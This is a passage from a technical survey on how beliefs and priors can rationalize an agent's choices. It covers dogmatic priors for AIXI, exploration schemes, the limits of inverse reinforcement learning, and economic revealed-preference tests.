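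An agent that cares only about its next reward can also be harder to control with a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter consider the task of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing. A dogmatic prior can still make a far-sighted AIXI follow this policy. But an AIXI that looks only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction. When it has learned that the policy's next guess will be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, and it ignores the rewards from later correct guesses.

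A short horizon helps less when obeying the policy gives a small reward at every step. In the example with two levers, an agent that looks one step ahead still expects a reward of 0.02 from the left lever and at most 0.0099 from the right one. It ignores the later zeros that the prior predicts for pulling the right lever, but the prior also predicts an immediate zero.

The best-known exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In an ergodic one, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so hell is impossible. If an agent's prior covers only these environments, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as the best possible policy.

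Leike stresses that the prior must be restricted to this class. It isn't enough for the agent to be in an ergodic environment if its prior still gives weight to inescapable ones. The growing horizon also matters. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a punishment of 1,000 steps is almost as bad as a permanent one, because all the later steps together carry only 0.004% of the total weight. An agent with such a fixed horizon can avoid exploring even if it knows it could recover.

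### Utility attached to the act itself

AIXI's rewards come from the environment, so it can be uncertain what reward an action will bring, and it can expect an action to lead to hell, a state where reward stays at its minimum forever. If utility attaches directly to an act, the agent has no uncertainty about that act's utility.

Suppose an agent will act once. It values pressing a button at 1 and not pressing it at 0, knows which button it is, and cares about nothing else. It may believe that pressing will flood a city or that refraining will cure a disease, but pressing is still worth 1 and refraining 0 in every state, so no belief about consequences can justify refraining. In terms of the general rule, the best outcome of refraining is worse for the agent than the worst outcome of pressing.

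Suppose the agent also cares about consequences, which add between 0 and R to the value of an act. The belief most favorable to refraining is that refraining brings R and pressing brings 0, which makes refraining worth R and pressing worth 1. So some belief justifies refraining if and only if R is at least 1.

The same reasoning covers an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every press, as long as it knows that it can press at every step. Pressing gives the highest possible reward at each step, so skipping a press only loses reward. But if the agent can doubt that it will be able to go on pressing, beliefs can again justify many other policies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to utility functions over whole histories, including histories that come to an end. A history records the agent's actions, so such a function can assign value to the presses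 themselves. Suppose again that each step counts 99% as much as the one before, and that the total for pressing forever is 1. An agent that believes that pressing now would end the history, but that pressing later would be safe, expects 0.01 from pressing now and 0.99 from skipping one press, so skipping is clearly best.

Even so, an agent that values only its own presses cannot justify never pressing, whatever it believes, because a single press is better than none. Fixed values therefore rule out some whole policies even when beliefs about consequences are unrestricted. They do so whenever the agent knows for certain that an act has value and nothing else could make up for its loss.

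### How long a description the prior needs

A dogmatic prior looks contrived, and one might hope to exclude it by demanding that priors be simple. Leike and Hutter measured how contrived their priors are by asking how many bits it takes to describe the altered universal machine on an ordinary one, and the reverse. Their upper bounds, apart from fixed constants, are:

| Prior | Bits to describe the altered machine on the ordinary one | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the altered one |
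|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | Enough to describe the policy and ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | Enough to describe the lifetime m | m |

For ε = 0.01, the entry on the right for the dogmatic prior is 7 bits, so by this measure the ordinary machine is still very simple to describe using the altered one. The number of bits needed in the other direction depends mostly on the policy. "Always pull left" takes few bits to describe, while a policy of 1,000 unrelated choices takes about 1,000.

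Limiting the description length of priors would therefore greatly reduce the number of policies that beliefs can enforce. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ priors can be described in at most 100 bits, and each can make at most one policy uniquely best. Over ten steps with two actions and two possible percepts, a policy specifies 1,023 choices, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Priors within the 100-bit limit can enforce only a tiny fraction of these, although that fraction includes very simple policies, such as never acting.

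But description length itself depends on the reference machine. Someone who started with a dogmatic machine would find the dogmatic prior simple. Leike and Hutter conclude that demanding short descriptions only moves the problem to the choice of machine. They mention that Markus Müller (2010) tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution over machines he was looking for does not exist.

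Young also considers a prior that averages the predictions of all universal machines, giving each a positive weight. Depending on the weights, the result can be any universal mixture, including the dogmatic priors, so averaging doesn't rule them out either. Young infers that if some priors are better for induction than others, whatever distinguishes them must restrict the weights.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people can expect each other to make. Anything else a learner knows would go into a separate store of information, whose influence appears explicitly in the error bounds. A dogma would then count as an additional assumption with its own length, and could not be hidden in the choice of machine. This would make dogmatic priors easier to identify, but it wouldn't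 show that the agreed machine is the right one.

Several participants in the forum discussion expected that an ordinary programming language, chosen without this problem in mind, would not produce dogmatic behavior, though one of them said this was an instinct, not a proof. Another noted that for any choice of language, an adversary could design an environment in which AIXI does badly. Leike and Hutter construct such an environment by working out AIXI's first action and sending the agent to hell for taking it.

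Leike also describes a *Gödel prior*, which paralyzes an agent without changing its beliefs. It applies to AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that follows a program only after proving that the program doesn't overestimate its own expected reward. Leike rewrites the universal machine so that its outputs, and therefore the prior probabilities, stay the same, but the agent's proof system can no longer prove that they do. As a result, no program passes the check and AIXItl never acts. An observer might mistakenly attribute this inaction to a fear of hell.

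### Agents that explore anyway

Another response to dogmatic priors is to make the agent explore regardless of its beliefs. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed a learning phase in which operators override the agent's choices and force it to try many actions. For example, forcing the agent to pull the right lever once would refute the threat of hell.

Another participant objected that no training phase can test everything. The agent's prior might give a large weight to an environment exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No action the operators could safely make the agent take would provide evidence against this. The same participant argued that the right amount of exploration must depend on the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could tell them apart would destroy the universe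 if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is.

Several algorithms build exploration into the agent's decision rule. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With Leike's version of the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred lacks the added threat. If the agent then deviates and receives any reward above 0, it knows the threat was false. Leike proved that under Thompson sampling the agent's expected performance converges to the best possible from its current position, in any environment in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends Thompson sampling to reduce the effects of a bad universal prior.

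Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a cruder method: their agent, AIQI, takes a random action with a small constant probability. AIQI has no model of the environment and predicts its future rewards directly from its history. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, its shortfall from the best possible performance eventually stays below any positive tolerance. A deterministic policy such as AIXI can't guarantee this in all computable environments when the tolerance is below 1/4. The proof for AIQI assumes that the true distribution of the agent's rewards is among the hypotheses it considers.

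Agents that are forced to explore no longer maximize expected utility under their own priors. Given a dogmatic prior, every random pull of the right lever is a terrible mistake. Forced exploration therefore changes what the agent does, but it doesn't shrink the set of policies that some prior would rationalize.

Exploration can also be dangerous, because sometimes the threat is real. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are sure to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. They proved that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent is certain either to destroy itself or to lose the ability to do so, which for a capable agent would mean losing much of its power to act. The agent has to keep trying everything to be sure that it isn't missing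 anything. Once it is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, it counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

An agent might instead refuse to commit to a single prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a game where one option may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and guards against the worst case. When the world was usually risky and an ordinary Bayesian agent correctly put the chance at 99%, the two behaved almost identically. The worst-case approach is meant for cases where a Bayesian agent wrongly puts the chance at 1%. However, it would not stop a dogma from enforcing a policy. An agent that counts hell among the possible results of deviating, and judges actions by their worst case, would value any deviation at 0, so it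 would obey even if obeying yielded almost no reward.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an agent's fear of novelty as a safety measure. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. Suppose it expects 0.9 from carrying on as before, while a new scheme would bring either 1 or −99. If p is the chance of the loss, the scheme's expected value is 1 − 100p, so the agent rejects it when p is more than 0.1%.

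Trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems, do the exploring. At step t, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. It also defers to a mentor whenever its own expected value drops to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also proved that its reward-maximizing policy never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has, provided the event has a simple enough description.

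## Separating a planner from a reward, and where false beliefs fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. Most methods assume that the agent usually picks good actions and correctly predicts their effects.

People often violate both assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without those assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. All the person's biases and false beliefs are part of the planner. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

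Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. If Paul has a planner like this, his walk towards the tiger is compatible with a desire to survive, a desire to die or a desire for ice cream.

Behavior alone thus rules out no reward function, which is a problem for an assistant, human or artificial, that wants to serve the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

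### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy π and tell us nothing about what the person wants:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Returns π for every reward function | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |

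On the first account, someone who drinks tea every morning wants nothing and does it by rote. On the second, they value doing exactly what they do. On the third, they hate what they do and always choose what they hate most.

The third pair is the second with both parts negated, and negating both parts of any pair leaves the policy unchanged. If −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p and −R produce the same policy as p and R. For example, a skilled gardener who wants the plants to live behaves exactly like one who wants them dead but always picks the worst way to kill them.

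### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs do well even under the natural rule of preferring the simplest pair that fits. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given the simplest pair that produces π, a program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get π, and then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π with a few more instructions.

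How many more depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, while every other pair needed an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if these conversions, and the negation of a pair, never add more than c bits. They prove that in such a language each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and any pair is within c bits of its negation. They leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable, much as the choice of machine was for dogmatic priors. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help single out the true pair, since a planner that just returns π takes no longer to run than π itself.

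They conjecture, with only informal arguments, that the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. Second, identifying mistakes takes information that behavior doesn't contain, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate values from mistakes and have not found one.

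The first reason is weak. The policy already includes what each person would pay for chocolate and wine, so every planner-reward pair that fits it must encode those numbers, and an intricate pair could still be the shortest way to generate intricate behavior. The second reason is better, because a degenerate pair doesn't have to classify anything as a mistake. But it doesn't prove that the intended pair is longer, since a compact theory of how someone thinks might generate both the behavior and the classification.

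The gap matters because "within c bits" can mean a large difference in probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. If the intended pair is the simplest, a preference for simplicity could favor it strongly, since the proofs limit its advantage only to a factor of 2ᶜ.

### Planners that maximize reward under some belief

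To rationalize a policy with fixed values, we need a planner that maximizes expected reward under some belief. Most planners in this theorem don't do this, so only some of the results above apply to the question about fixed values.

If payoffs are known, the first theorem fails, because no belief justifies a dominated policy. In the umbrella example, someone who minimizes expected utility carries the broken umbrella at any positive chance of rain, which a maximizer would never do. An observer who knows the utilities can therefore conclude that this person either isn't maximizing them or is mistaken about something besides the weather.

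A maximizer can act like the planner that ignores reward only if all policies tie. Suppose it follows π both for some reward function and for its negative. Then π has both the highest and the lowest expected reward of any available policy, so the agent must believe that all policies are equally good. An example would be a person who follows π out of habit and thinks that nothing they do affects the outcome.

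False beliefs can fully account for the greedy pair, because choosing the highest immediate reward is optimal for someone who believes that their actions have no influence on later rewards. But the pair fits π only because its reward was chosen to suit π, so it doesn't show that beliefs alone can rationalize any behavior when the reward is fixed in advance.

The third pair is ruled out if the person knows that each act prescribed by π lowers their total reward by 1. Following π to the end then gives the lowest possible total, and departing from it even once gives a higher one, whatever happens next. As with the agent that valued pressing a button, no beliefs about consequences can make following π the better choice.

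Two maximizers with known payoffs can have opposite values and still act alike if their beliefs differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards give her a full house that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confident play shows that he has them. Calling is the best choice under either explanation, although the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

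The card probabilities favor the first explanation. Alice can see seven cards, which leaves 990 possible hands for Bob, and only one of them beats her. If the stakes are even, the second explanation requires her to think Bob is at least 989 times as likely to show such confidence with that hand as he is, on average, with the others. An observer who knew how she reads Bob's behavior could therefore rule it out, but not one who allows her any belief about what his confidence means.

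### A maximizer who has two actions the wrong way round

When reward depends only on outcomes and the agent may be wrong about what its actions do, a maximizer can imitate a minimizer. Imagine five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5, in which each step earns a reward equal to the number of the room the agent is then in. One button moves the agent a room to the left and another a room to the right, unless a wall is in the way. The agent starts in room 3 and always presses left:

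| Button pressed three times | What happens | Total reward | What an agent with the buttons swapped expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Rooms 2, 1, 1 | 4 | Rooms 4, 5, 5, for a total of 14 |
| Right | Rooms 4, 5, 5 | 14 | Rooms 2, 1, 1, for a total of 4 |

An agent that understands the buttons and minimizes reward would press left. An agent that maximizes the same reward but thinks the left button moves it right would also press left. The two agents act the same way in every room, and the second agent's false belief explains its behavior without any change to the reward function.

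Swapping every pair of actions in a maximizer's beliefs doesn't always make it act like a minimizer. Suppose the left door leads to a further choice between two doors, worth 0 and 10, while the right door leads straight to a reward of 5. A minimizer goes left and then takes the 0. A maximizer that believes both pairs of doors are swapped goes right, because it thinks that door leads to the choice that includes the 10. To copy the minimizer, it must have true beliefs about the first pair of doors and swapped beliefs about the second.

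For a single choice there is a general recipe, with any number of actions. If there are m possible outcomes and p(o | a) is the true probability that action a leads to outcome o, give the maximizer the belief

q(o | a) = (1 − p(o | a)) / (m − 1)

Under this belief, an action's expected reward is the sum of the rewards of all m outcomes minus the action's true expected reward, all divided by m − 1. The action with the lowest true expected reward therefore looks best. If three buttons deliver a prize with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 30%, the maximizer thinks the probabilities are 20%, 50% and 70%, and presses the third button.

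The same q works for every reward function over those outcomes, so watching the agent make one-off choices for many different prizes would not distinguish a minimizer from a maximizer with this belief. Their reactions to results might. The maximizer in the corridor expects to reach room 4 but finds itself in room 2, which should make it doubt its belief about what the buttons do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the policy depends only on the current situation, so the agent never learns from such surprises.

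### Inferring a mistaken model from known rewards

If an observer knows what someone wants, that person's errors can reveal what they believe. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an early method based on this idea. Its algorithm takes a person's actions on tasks with known rewards and searches for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make those choices close to optimal. It assumes that the person is more likely, but not certain, to choose actions that seem better to them.

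With only one task, the algorithm could explain any behavior by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal, so that all actions seem equally good to them. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, since a single set of beliefs then has to account for behavior in all of them. They also tried limiting the errors that the algorithm could attribute to the person, who could think that one action has the effect of another, as in the corridor, but couldn't expect an effect that no available action has. In simulations, using more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and so did the limit when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

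They then tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It used this to infer where a player was trying to go, and replaced the player's action with one that would go there in the actual game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. The improvement suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it can't show that the players held them. As Reddy and colleagues point out, someone who understands the game perfectly may still plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to calculate.

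In a simulated grid, a method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' own method.

### Assumptions that make inference possible again

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, replied to the impossibility result by adding modest assumptions about the planner. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't sufficient, because consistently maximizing R produces the same behavior as consistently minimizing −R. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks.

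They tested these ideas on simulated agents moving around small grids. Some agents were optimal, some were shortsighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. Half of them also chose with random noise. The score is how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function:

| Assumption about the agent | Average score |
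|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy, but otherwise rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, with known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, with learning started from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the assumption of near-optimality. The overconfident agents in this experiment maximize reward but trust their moves too much, so they fit the restriction to maximizers with false beliefs. Their errors alone did little harm, since the method that assumed optimality scored 87.5% on them. When the agents also chose noisily, that method scored 7.0%, while the planner learned from an optimal start scored 86.3%.

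This evidence is limited to simple simulations. All the methods in the table also used a neural network that only approximates planning, and the approximation lowered their scores. For an optimal agent, the method with known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact model of the agent scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

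Their assumptions also exclude some people whose beliefs could rationalize their behavior. Someone who mistakes each button in the corridor for the other acts as far from optimally as possible. A method that assumes near-optimal behavior would probably infer that this person likes room 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, because observed behavior can't establish them. They think people rely on shared normative assumptions whenever they judge one another's motives.

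If an observer is at all wrong about what an agent believes its actions do, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for the standard models of behavior, with rewards that may depend on where an action leads. For example, if an agent is sure that a button never opens a trapdoor, we cannot learn from its use of the button how much it would mind falling. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also find that very mild errors in the assumed model of behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

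An agent's false belief can make its preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about the belief. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its path doesn't show which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Recent work on inferring beliefs and rewards together

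Economists face the same problem when they estimate what people want from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain it by counting in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With 10 situations and three actions, even a complete record of how often the agent takes each action in each situation contains only 20 independent numbers. By their formula, the agent's rewards, beliefs about what actions do, and patience together comprise 321 independent numbers, so many combinations fit the record equally well.

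The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This rules out false beliefs from the start, which makes rewards easier to infer. Recent methods mostly avoid joint inference in other ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behavior in tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behavior without a separate model of the planner. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates their beliefs and then treats those estimates as given. Its developers leave the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

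*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gets further in a more restricted setting, where people decide how much costly information to gather before they choose. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher who doesn't know the agent's prior can still recover one part of the utility function from choices, even if that prior is wrong. They can recover only some features of the rest. A researcher who knows the whole utility function can also recover the prior from choices.

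Fixing the reward removes only some of the ambiguity. In the example with 10 situations, beliefs about the effects of actions still account for about 300 of the 321 numbers. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, but they still had to restrict the form of the players' beliefs.

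## What observed choices can rule out when the utility is known

The tennis researchers could assume they knew what the players wanted. An observer who can assume this can test whether any beliefs would make a record of choices fit those values. Some set of beliefs can usually explain one short sequence of choices, but sometimes no beliefs can explain the frequencies of choices in a population or a long list of choices by one agent.

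In what follows, the agent again knows the payoff of each action in each state. The observer knows these payoffs too, but not the agent's prior or the information it receives.

### Choices made one after another

De Oliveira and Lamba study an agent that makes several decisions and may receive a signal before each one. They count a sequence of actions as rationalized if, for some prior and some information structure, an optimal policy produces that sequence with positive probability.

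In their first example, a project needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1. It returns 4 if conditions turn out to be good and nothing if they turn out to be bad. The payoffs to the company's CEO are:

| Sequence | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
| Invest twice | 2 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling back is worse than staying out in both states, so no belief could justify committing to that sequence in advance. But the CEO can learn something between the two rounds. Suppose early reports lead the CEO to believe that good conditions are 80% likely. Investing twice then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the CEO invests. Later a bad report lowers the chance to 10%. Investing again would now give an expected total of −1.6, while pulling back gives −1, so the CEO pulls back. The news available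 at the time justifies each decision, though critics might call the CEO incompetent because staying out would have been better in either state.

De Oliveira and Lamba call a sequence *apparently dominated* if another sequence, or a random mixture of sequences, is better in every state. If a sequence is not apparently dominated, then by the Wald-Pearce lemma some fixed belief makes it best, even if the agent learns nothing along the way. Apparently dominated sequences are the harder cases because information can justify only some of them.

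The second example shows that information can't always justify waiting. A firm must bet on technology X or Y, and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait before choosing, which multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Waiting brings at most 5δ and betting at once brings at least 3, so waiting makes no sense if δ is below 3/5. In fact, it makes no sense if δ is below 4/5, because the firm could toss a coin between X and Y now and get an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right.

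If δ is at least 4/5, waiting is optimal for a firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn which technology is right. So an observer who sees the firm wait and assumes it is rational can conclude, without knowing anything about the firm's information, that the delay itself reduces its payoff by at most a fifth.

### Advice that the agent could follow

The coin toss is an example of what de Oliveira and Lamba call a *deviation rule*, which specifies what the agent should do in place of each action it planned. An observer can propose such a rule without knowing the agent's information, because the agent's plans already reflect that information.

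The agent must be able to follow the advice at the time. The firm would benefit from the advice "Whatever you would bet on after waiting, bet on it now", but can't follow it because it doesn't yet know which technology it will choose. It can follow "If you were going to wait, toss a coin and bet now". A deviation rule can therefore depend on what the agent has done and is about to do, but not on later choices, which may reflect information the agent hasn't received yet.

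A deviation rule *truly dominates* a sequence if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives a higher payoff than that sequence in every state.
2. It never gives a lower payoff than any other sequence the agent might have followed, in any state.

The main theorem is that a sequence cannot be rationalized if and only if some deviation rule truly dominates it.

In the investment example, the CEO would do better to stay out whenever they would otherwise invest and then pull back, but they can't follow this rule because they don't know at the first round whether they will pull back. The closest feasible rule is never to invest. It gains 1 whenever the CEO would have pulled back, but loses 2 whenever the CEO would have invested twice and conditions are good, which violates the second condition. The chance of investing twice made the first investment worthwhile, so a fair test has to take it into account.

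To prove one direction, suppose a rule truly dominates a sequence, and take any policy that sometimes leads to that sequence. If the agent adds the rule to its policy, it gains whenever the sequence would have occurred and loses nothing otherwise. The original policy was therefore not optimal, whatever the agent believed.

For the other direction, de Oliveira and Lamba first replace each signal with a recommendation to do what the agent would have done after receiving it. If the original policy was optimal, following the recommendations is optimal too. If no system of recommendations can rationalize the sequence, then for every system that sometimes recommends the sequence, some deviation rule would make the agent better off. An argument similar to the minimax step behind the Wald-Pearce lemma shows that a single rule would make the agent better off under all of these systems. With only one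 decision, the theorem reduces to that lemma.

An observer can use linear programming to search for such a rule. The investment example has 27 rules without randomization, and only three of them matter for the test. As with single actions, a justifiable sequence stays justifiable when risk aversion increases.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it learns. It therefore doesn't cover a company that invests partly to find out whether a project will work, though Makris and Renou (2023) have extended the single-sequence result to such cases.

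### Why one sequence cannot test updating

The CEO's probability of good conditions fell from 80% to 10% because of a bad report, but the CEO would have done the same thing if it had fallen because of a bad mood. As long as an agent gives every state some probability, a suitable signal could move the agent from its current belief to any other by Bayes' rule, even if that signal was very unlikely. An observer who sees only one sequence of choices can therefore always suppose that such a signal arrived.

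In a footnote, de Oliveira and Lamba credit the economist Andrew Caplin with pointing out a consequence of this. A model in which agents violate Bayesian updating could rationalize the same single sequences as the Bayesian model, provided both models assign zero probability to the same states. The condition matters because a Bayesian who assigns a state zero probability can't later assign it a positive one. For example, a Bayesian CEO who was certain of good conditions at the first round would never pull back at the second.

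### How often a population can make a choice

Bad moods are easier to detect in a population. Suppose many firms face the investment problem with the same payoffs and prior, and each gets independent signals. They cannot all invest and then pull back, because firms that expected this would stay out.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove that at most two-thirds of them can. Compared with staying out, a firm that pulls back loses 1 and a firm that invests twice gains at most 2. If a share f of the firms pulls back and the rest invest twice, the average gain is at most

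2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f

This is negative if f is more than 2/3, in which case never investing would have been better on average.

This limit can be reached. Suppose half of all projects are good, and firms learn nothing before the first round. Before the second round, all firms with bad projects and a third of those with good projects receive a bad report. After a bad report, a firm's project has a 25% chance of being good, and pulling back and continuing have the same expected payoff. In total, 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of firms receive a bad report. The expected payoff from investing in the first round is zero, so firms are only just willing to start.

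In a simplified version of a model by Ely and Szydlowski (2020), the same reasoning limits how far a manager can exploit an employee by controlling what the employee learns. Suppose finishing a task is worth 3 to the employee and each round of effort costs 2. An easy task takes one round and a hard task takes two. Two rounds of effort leave the employee with −1 whether the task is easy or hard, so never starting would be better. But an employee who starts hoping the task is easy and then learns it is hard will do the second round, because that round costs 2 and brings 3. With these numbers, the manager can get two rounds of effort at most half the time, because if it happened more often, employees would do better on average by never starting.

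For firms choosing between technologies, the share that waits and then chooses X can be at most 3 − 2/δ when δ is at least 4/5. This is 50% for δ = 0.8 and about 78% for δ = 0.9. If nearly all firms ended up choosing X, they would have expected to, and could have saved time by choosing it at once. The proof supports this limit only for firms that wait and then choose X, although the paper's introduction applies it to all firms that wait. If the odds are even at the start and waiting will bring full information, every firm can rationally wait at any δ of at least 4/5, and half will then choose X.

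The limit can also narrow down the firms' values. If 90% of firms wait and then choose X, δ must be at least 2/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.95. An observer who saw just one firm wait could conclude only that δ was at least 0.8.

These limits depend on assumptions that the single-sequence theorem doesn't need. The firms' signals must be independent. If all the firms follow the same market news that is first good and then bad, they can all rationally invest and then pull back. The firms' expectations must also be right on average. If every CEO overestimates the chance of good news in the second round, far more than two-thirds of them may pull back.

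Even with population data, information can often explain why people plan one thing and later choose another, so such changes don't necessarily show inconsistent preferences. According to de Oliveira and Lamba, Taubinsky and Strack (2022) found that choices in a two-period problem can rule out consistent preferences only when there is a complete reversal.

### When the observer also sees the states

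The test becomes simpler if the observer knows which state occurred each time. Let π(a, s) be the share of cases in which the agent took action a and the state was s. Adding up these shares over actions gives the frequency of each state, which serves as the agent's prior. Some information structure explains the data if and only if, for every action a and every alternative b,

Σₛ π(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

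Economists call these the *obedience* inequalities, and Bergemann and Morris (2016) used them to study games in which the observer doesn't know the players' information. The name comes from treating each action as a recommendation that the agent obeys. The inequality holds if an agent that knows only that it has been told to take a can't gain by switching to b. If all the inequalities hold, recommendations made with the frequencies in π would produce the observed behavior. If one fails, the agent would have gained by replacing every a with b, so its behavior isn't consistent with optimal choice under any information.

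Suppose we watch the umbrella carrier for 100 days, 30 of them rainy:

| Action | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a sound umbrella | 10 | 20 |
| Take nothing | 20 | 50 |

With the original utilities, an umbrella is worth 6 more than nothing in the rain and 2 less when it's dry. The person took nothing on 70 days, 20 of them rainy. Carrying an umbrella on all 70 would have gained 20 × 6 = 120 and lost 50 × 2 = 100, so no information about the weather can explain this record if the person knows how often it rains and how reliable their information is. If only 15 of those days had been rainy, switching would have gained 90 and lost 110, and this comparison would not have ruled out the record.

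Any single day could still be explained, since the person might have had good reason to expect dry weather, but they can't have had good reason on all 70 days because it rained on more than a quarter of them. Someone who trusted dry forecasts too much could produce this record, so a failure may come from false beliefs about the forecast or from poor choices.

Caplin and Martin (2015) proposed a test of the same kind for people who perceive the state imperfectly. Their condition, *no improving action switches*, requires that no systematic replacement of one action by another would raise average utility. De Oliveira and Lamba describe this condition as analogous to their own, except that their deviation rules must also respect the order in which the agent makes decisions.

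### When posteriors have to average to the prior

An analyst often knows how frequently an agent takes each action but not what the state was each time. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge who decides whether to grant bail. The analyst can count how often the judge grants it, but rarely knows how often the judge grants it to defendants who would reoffend and how often to those who would not. The analyst can still ask which priors and utility functions would make the overall frequency consistent with a judge who has some information about the risk.

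The judge may hold any belief about a particular defendant, but across all defendants these beliefs must average to the prior. If f(a) is the frequency of action a, and q(s | a) is the judge's average belief in state s when taking that action, then for each state

Σₐ f(a) · q(s | a) = p(s)

Each q must also be a belief under which a is optimal.

Suppose the judge believes that 20% of defendants would reoffend. Suppose also that, given the judge's values, detention is best only if the risk is at least 50%. Can the judge detain 60% of defendants? The average risk among the detained is at least 50%, and among the released it can't be below zero. The overall average is therefore at least

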